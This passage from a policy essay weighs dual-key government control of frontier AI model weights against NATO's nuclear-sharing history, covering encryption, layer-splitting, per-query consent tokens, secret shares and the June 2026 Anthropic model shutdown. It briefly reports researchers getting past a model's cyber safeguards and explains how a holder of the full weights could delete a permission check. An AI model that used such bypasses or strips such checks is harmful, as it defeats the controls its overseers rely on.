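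Some faster systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable to the operator. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used eight H100 chips to process an encrypted 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model in about 25 seconds. Joint computation on encrypted weights is not currently practical for a frontier model in daily use.

### Dividing or inspecting the machines

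Another option is to split the model between the two countries. A large language model consists of many layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. One government could hold the first half of the layers and the other the second half, so that every answer would require both. This would be far faster than encrypted computation, although sending data between the countries would delay each token.

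The governments would have to start dividing the model during training, or one side would already have seen all of it. Each government would also hold half the weights in readable form and could try to train a replacement for the missing half. Seeing the intermediate results that enter or leave the missing half would make this easier. Das and colleagues cite recent attacks that recovered hidden weights or users' inputs from systems that relied on splitting or shuffling without full encryption.

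Dividing a model also conflicts with the strictest security advice. The SL5 draft keeps each group of machines with direct access to the weights in a single facility and limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say these restrictions might make training across several sites infeasible, and they don't settle whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a capable state.

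The limit on outgoing data would be useful at a single shared site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending a copy out at one megabit per second would take about three months. However, a busy public service would need a much faster connection, and the limit would not stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive.

Joint inspection could help detect physical attacks on the hardware. The SL5 draft already requires two authorized people in the most protected areas at all times, and two governments could require one from each country. Inspectors could watch for people opening machines or removing equipment, the kind of attack that chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. But they would see only the sites they knew about, and a host government that wanted to act quickly could send them home. The two-person rule would also depend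 on the people on site following it, as it did at the Thor sites.

### What the governments would consent to

A joint lock could apply to a training run, a release, a class of uses or each query. Sastry and colleagues would use signatures to enforce consent to a training run. Requiring consent at that stage would let either government stop a model from being built, and the governments would need to give consent only occasionally. However, it would not give them joint control over the finished weights.

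A release is easier to judge because both governments can test the model first. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but the governments can later close a service they opened to customers, provided neither has kept a copy of the weights.

The governments could instead approve some classes of use, such as medical research, and exclude others, such as offensive cyber operations. They could release keys only to software with agreed filters and logs, and renew permission every month. The filters would make mistakes, partly because the same request can serve different purposes, as when someone asks a model to find a flaw in a program in order to repair it or exploit it. Still, this seems the most workable form of continuing consent, since each government would review a manageable number of rules and could stop renewing if it disliked the results.

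Consent to each query would give the closest control, but officials could not keep up with a service in constant use. At 1,000 queries a second, or 86.4 million a day, a government would need 30,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to spend ten seconds on each query. It could use software to sign automatically, but it would then be consenting to the software's rule, which again means approving a class of uses.

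*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a model works properly only if its owner issues a permission token for each input. To get a token, the user sends the owner a transformed version of the input, which could be a cryptographic commitment that hides the text. If two governments used such commitments, they would approve requests they could not read. Without them, each government would see the other's queries, including any from intelligence services.

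The scheme also has to work against somebody who holds the whole model. If the check is a simple step before the model runs, that person can delete it. Cheng and colleagues prove that a stronger version is possible in theory, given a way to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can separate the check from the rest, but no practical way to do this exists for a large model. They also prove that no version is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries, because the answers help the attacker reconstruct the model. Their working system instead relies on detecting unauthorized use afterwards and penalising it.

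### Lost and withheld shares

A lock that needs both shares cannot be opened if either is missing. If the second state loses its share, 4, the first still has 12 but cannot rule out any of the 13 possible keys. Each state can guard against accidental loss by keeping spare copies of its own share, but this does not help if the other state refuses to cooperate. A government that relied on the model to defend its networks could lose access to it in the middle of a crisis because of an unrelated quarrel.

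This gives each government a strong reason to keep a secret backup of the key or the weights, even if it doesn't plan to betray its partner. It may only want positive control, as NATO's commanders did when they kept armed aircraft on alert. But one hidden backup ends the other government's veto, and a government that suspects its partner has a backup will want its own.

A third share would reduce the temptation. In the example, a neutral country or international body could hold f(3) = 9 and step in if either government lost its share or withheld it unreasonably. The third holder could also join one government to unlock the model over the other's objection, so neither government could block its use alone.

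## Would a second key give an ally real influence?

Suppose the lock works, and neither government can open or run the shared model without the other. Whether the weaker partner should want this depends on what it fears. Writers on alliances distinguish two fears. Abandonment is the fear that the patron, the stronger state that has promised protection, will not act when the ally needs it. Entrapment is the fear that the patron will act against the ally's wishes and drag it into a war. NATO's European members had both fears in the late 1950s. They doubted that an American president would risk American cities to save theirs, but also worried that the United States might start using nuclear weapons without asking them.

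The political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that one fear normally falls as the other rises. Betts thinks both can be strong at once if a president bullies allies and adversaries alike.

A veto does not help an ally against abandonment. The British officer could keep a Thor missile on its pad by withholding his key, but he could not make the American officer turn his. A veto does help against entrapment, but only with the weapons it covers. A British refusal in 1960 would have stopped 60 missiles and left the United States free to attack with the rest of its nuclear force.

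To protect against abandonment, each key would have to work alone. In 2026 the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press proposed something like this for NATO, with weapons that could be used if any one of the American, British and French leaders agreed. Michael Rühle, a former NATO official, calls such schemes unrealistic in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He doubts that France would launch nuclear weapons for NATO while the other two nuclear powers objected. The scheme would also leave no leader able to veto another's decision to use the weapons.

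The term "dual control" can hide this difference. In a survey of South Korean elites that Betts discusses, well over half of those initially opposed to nuclear weapons for their country preferred a sharing arrangement with dual control, while little more than a tenth favoured building their own. But if dual control lets either government refuse, South Korea would still have no weapon to use if the Americans stayed out.

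### The Multilateral Force

NATO's most ambitious attempt to answer both fears was the Multilateral Force of the early 1960s. Eisenhower and General Norstad had imagined NATO as "the fourth atomic power", and in 1960 officials considered giving its council control of 300 Polaris missiles. Under Kennedy, the idea became a fleet with multinational crews and jointly owned missiles. Most of the vessels would be surface ships, which allowed the Europeans a larger role but were easier for the Soviet Union to attack. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) describes a submarine version with a dual key.

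The allies never settled who could order the fleet to fire. Giving every member a veto would probably have paralysed the fleet in a crisis, while a majority vote could have committed a country to nuclear war against its will. The Europeans could be sure of using the fleet without Washington only if the United States gave up its veto, and no president after Eisenhower favoured that. The fleet was also too small to carry out a whole war plan, so Europe would still have depended on American weapons outside it.

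A later RAND study concluded that the Europeans had never made clear whether they hoped to fire the weapons themselves or to stop others from firing them. Betts answers that they wanted both, as the Americans did, and that no design could provide both. If one side is certain it can fire, the other cannot be certain of stopping it.

The plan survived for several years because it let diplomats show that they took the allies' fears seriously while putting off a choice that would have exposed the plan's weakness. Few military professionals thought it sensible, the Soviet Union objected to it, and Washington eventually dropped it. NATO kept the American bombs with coded locks and set up the Nuclear Planning Group.

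In 1961, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter raised the basic objection that joint controls gave no assurance that a NATO force would respond to an attack, and "none that SAC will not". No ally could restrain SAC, the Strategic Air Command.

### The case for sharing

Betts applies the same test to everything NATO has done since and concludes that sharing has been "only a symbolic compromise" between relying entirely on Washington and having a national arsenal. An ally still cannot use the weapons if Washington stays out of a war, or stop Washington from escalating one. He accepts that symbols can matter politically.

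Defenders of nuclear sharing mostly cite its peacetime effects. Rühle argues that allies take part to share the risks and burdens of deterrence and to be heard in nuclear deliberations. Van Hooft adds that the Nuclear Planning Group gives them some insight into American planning and targeting, and a chance to be consulted. Countries near Russia and North Korea evidently see some value in this, since Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's arrangements and South Korean leaders have asked Washington to explore something similar.

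The largest claim made for nuclear sharing is that it kept allies from building their own bombs. West Germany, Italy and Norway all considered or began nuclear weapons programmes, and van Hooft thinks American guarantees, including sharing, were crucial in dissuading allies from pursuing them. According to Rühle, West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 on the condition that American nuclear protection continued.

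It is hard to say how much of this was due to sharing itself. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also considered or began nuclear weapons programmes and gave them up without an arrangement like NATO's. Betts thinks the Multilateral Force may have reduced European interest in national arsenals but that other American pressure mattered more. The voice in planning is a more plausible benefit. It can give an ally influence before a crisis, although it doesn't depend on a second key.

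### One locked model among many

With AI, abandonment could mean that an ally loses access to a model it needs to defend its networks. Entrapment could mean that the patron uses a model for a cyberattack and the victim retaliates against the ally as well.

Wohlstetter's objection is stronger here because there are many models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable American models in 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Not all of these were at the frontier, but several American companies compete there. If an ally refused to let the United States use a jointly locked model for an attack, an American agency could use another company's model.

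This is why MacAskill's plan restricts frontier training outside the joint project. A monopoly would make each veto matter much more. Each refusal would also hurt the members more, since they would have no comparable model to fall back on.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly the American government could block access without a joint lock. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws.

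At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, but the company complied. The legal basis for the order included a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. According to the Harvard Law Review's blog, an exception for widely available software might have given Anthropic a defence.

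The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order did not remove the ability that prompted it, since other models had it too.

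On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Tristan Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American users while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

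The allies had no formal part in any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, a role that resembles the voice in planning that NATO offers allies, but British users still lost access to the model along with everyone else. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in France a few days later. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, found that they did not discuss the order and reached no conclusive result.

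The allies experienced abandonment, and a second key would not have restored their access, because a veto can only keep the model off. But a second key might have given them something to bargain with. An ally whose consent was needed for American use could have refused to let the 100 American organisations resume on 26 June until its own hospitals and companies could too.

An order aimed at foreigners accidentally cut off American customers too, because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. This presumably added to the pressure to settle. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans and left foreign users waiting much longer.

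### Private owners and the cost of refusal

The American government owns its nuclear warheads, but Anthropic owns Fable 5. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to go public. Two governments that agreed on a joint lock would have to buy the model, compel Anthropic by law, or persuade it to join.

The company can also make its own decisions about access. Anthropic chose who first received Mythos. Before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the administration's request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. AI companies want foreign customers, so they are often on the allies' side, but they also want federal contracts and a smooth stock market listing. When the controls ended, Anthropic's announcement promised American agencies, but not allied governments, earlier access to its new models, along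 with staff and computing power for testing them.

Refusal is also more disruptive than it was with nuclear weapons, because nobody loses income when a missile isn't launched. When Fable 5 went offline, British hospitals, companies and researchers lost access to it, as the MP Al Carns complained in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers have only a few months to recover a model's costs before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that the current investment in data centres assumes a worldwide market.

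An ally that vetoed a release would therefore face complaints from its own users and from Washington, and these would grow each week. It could probably hold out for a few days over a serious safety concern, but seems unlikely to last a year. The harm from a delay also makes even a short refusal a powerful threat, which is one reason for Washington not to grant the veto.

Another reason is that delay may help a rival. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a customer who loses an American service can download a substitute, though probably a weaker one. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it.

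### Could rivals use the same arrangement?

The United States and China each have more to fear from the other's AI than from an ally's, so a veto over the other side would be worth more to them, but it would be much harder to arrange. Britain and the United States wanted the Thor missiles ready against the same enemy, and both lost something if the missiles could not be fired. A rival might gain by always refusing to turn its key. Each government would also have good reason to keep its best models outside the dual-key system, and each would need to inspect the other's data centres to be sure the other had not done so.

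Even much looser cooperation is difficult. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, some analysts suggested negotiating limits on both countries' models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) consider that too ambitious in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without making that policy conditional on the other's agreement.

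They would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, because the subject has become "politically radioactive" in Washington. If the two governments cannot discuss access to models, they are far from ready to share control of them. A narrower arrangement might still be possible, such as requiring both governments' signatures for the largest training runs. But that would give each government a veto over the other's most advanced work, and it would require much more trust and verification than these talks would.

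### What allies could do instead

Since the allies' immediate problem is access, they could try to negotiate for it. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht proposes long-term agreements between governments and the leading developers, covering the private sector as well as the state. His other safeguards depend on the severity of the risk. If a supplier raises prices, a country can switch, as long as it doesn't depend on one company. If suppliers ration computing power, domestic data centres and contracts in several countries help. Against a complete cut-off, he suggests secure domestic facilities for the most sensitive uses and, as a fallback, a somewhat weaker model from a close ally, such as France's Mistral.

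Leicht concedes that no contract removes all the risk. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June that no deal yet guaranteed access to frontier models. He thinks a good offer would serve American interests too, because allies who cannot rely on American AI may spend their money trying to replace it. This resembles the argument that nuclear guarantees discouraged allies from building their own bombs.

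The allies have some leverage because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs. Leicht favors using this leverage aggressively in negotiations. The Brookings analysis advises against using it to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation in which Washington could restrict advanced chips. Withholding chipmaking equipment would also work slowly, and could hardly have restored a model during the 18-day shutdown in June. The threat of withholding it is more likely to help, by making Washington hesitate before a shutdown. Buying more from American companies may have a similar effect. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that these companies will resist restrictions that would lose them major customers.

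Other countries could instead build a frontier model together, as in the Oxford Martin plan for "AI bridge powers". *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries that depend on American or Chinese AI can be cut off, while those that avoid it fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership could avoid both problems. They also expect that its members' differing interests would make it harder for the partnership to withhold a model than for a single state to do so.

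The blueprint projected that the hardware and energy for a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster would cost about $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that. But a developer also needs to run many experiments and train a new model every few months, and Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The blueprint also counted on five very large European computing centres by 2027, but the European Commission didn't open its tender for them until July 2026. Leicht thinks such projects are trying to catch up with a frontier that advances faster than they do.

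The partnership would also depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Washington could refuse to sell more, but this veto would be slower than the one it used in June because chips already delivered would normally keep working. A European fallback model would also help only if it were better than the models still available, which throughout the shutdown included Anthropic's older ones.

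France and Germany could go further and put the weights of a European model, or a licensed American one, under joint custody. They have had trouble with smaller joint projects. Quaero, a search engine they began in 2005, split after disagreements, and both halves had ended by 2013. Their joint fighter aircraft project with Spain collapsed in June 2026. The former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt told GZERO Media (2026) that France had wanted a small plane for its aircraft carrier, while Germany had wanted a heavier one with a longer range. The two governments could similarly disagree about a model's military uses.

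If two European governments each held one of two shares required to run the model, either could shut the other out, recreating the problem Europe had with Washington. If each held a complete copy on its own soil, neither could veto the other's use, but both could keep running the model during a dispute. The second design is better for governments that mainly fear losing access.
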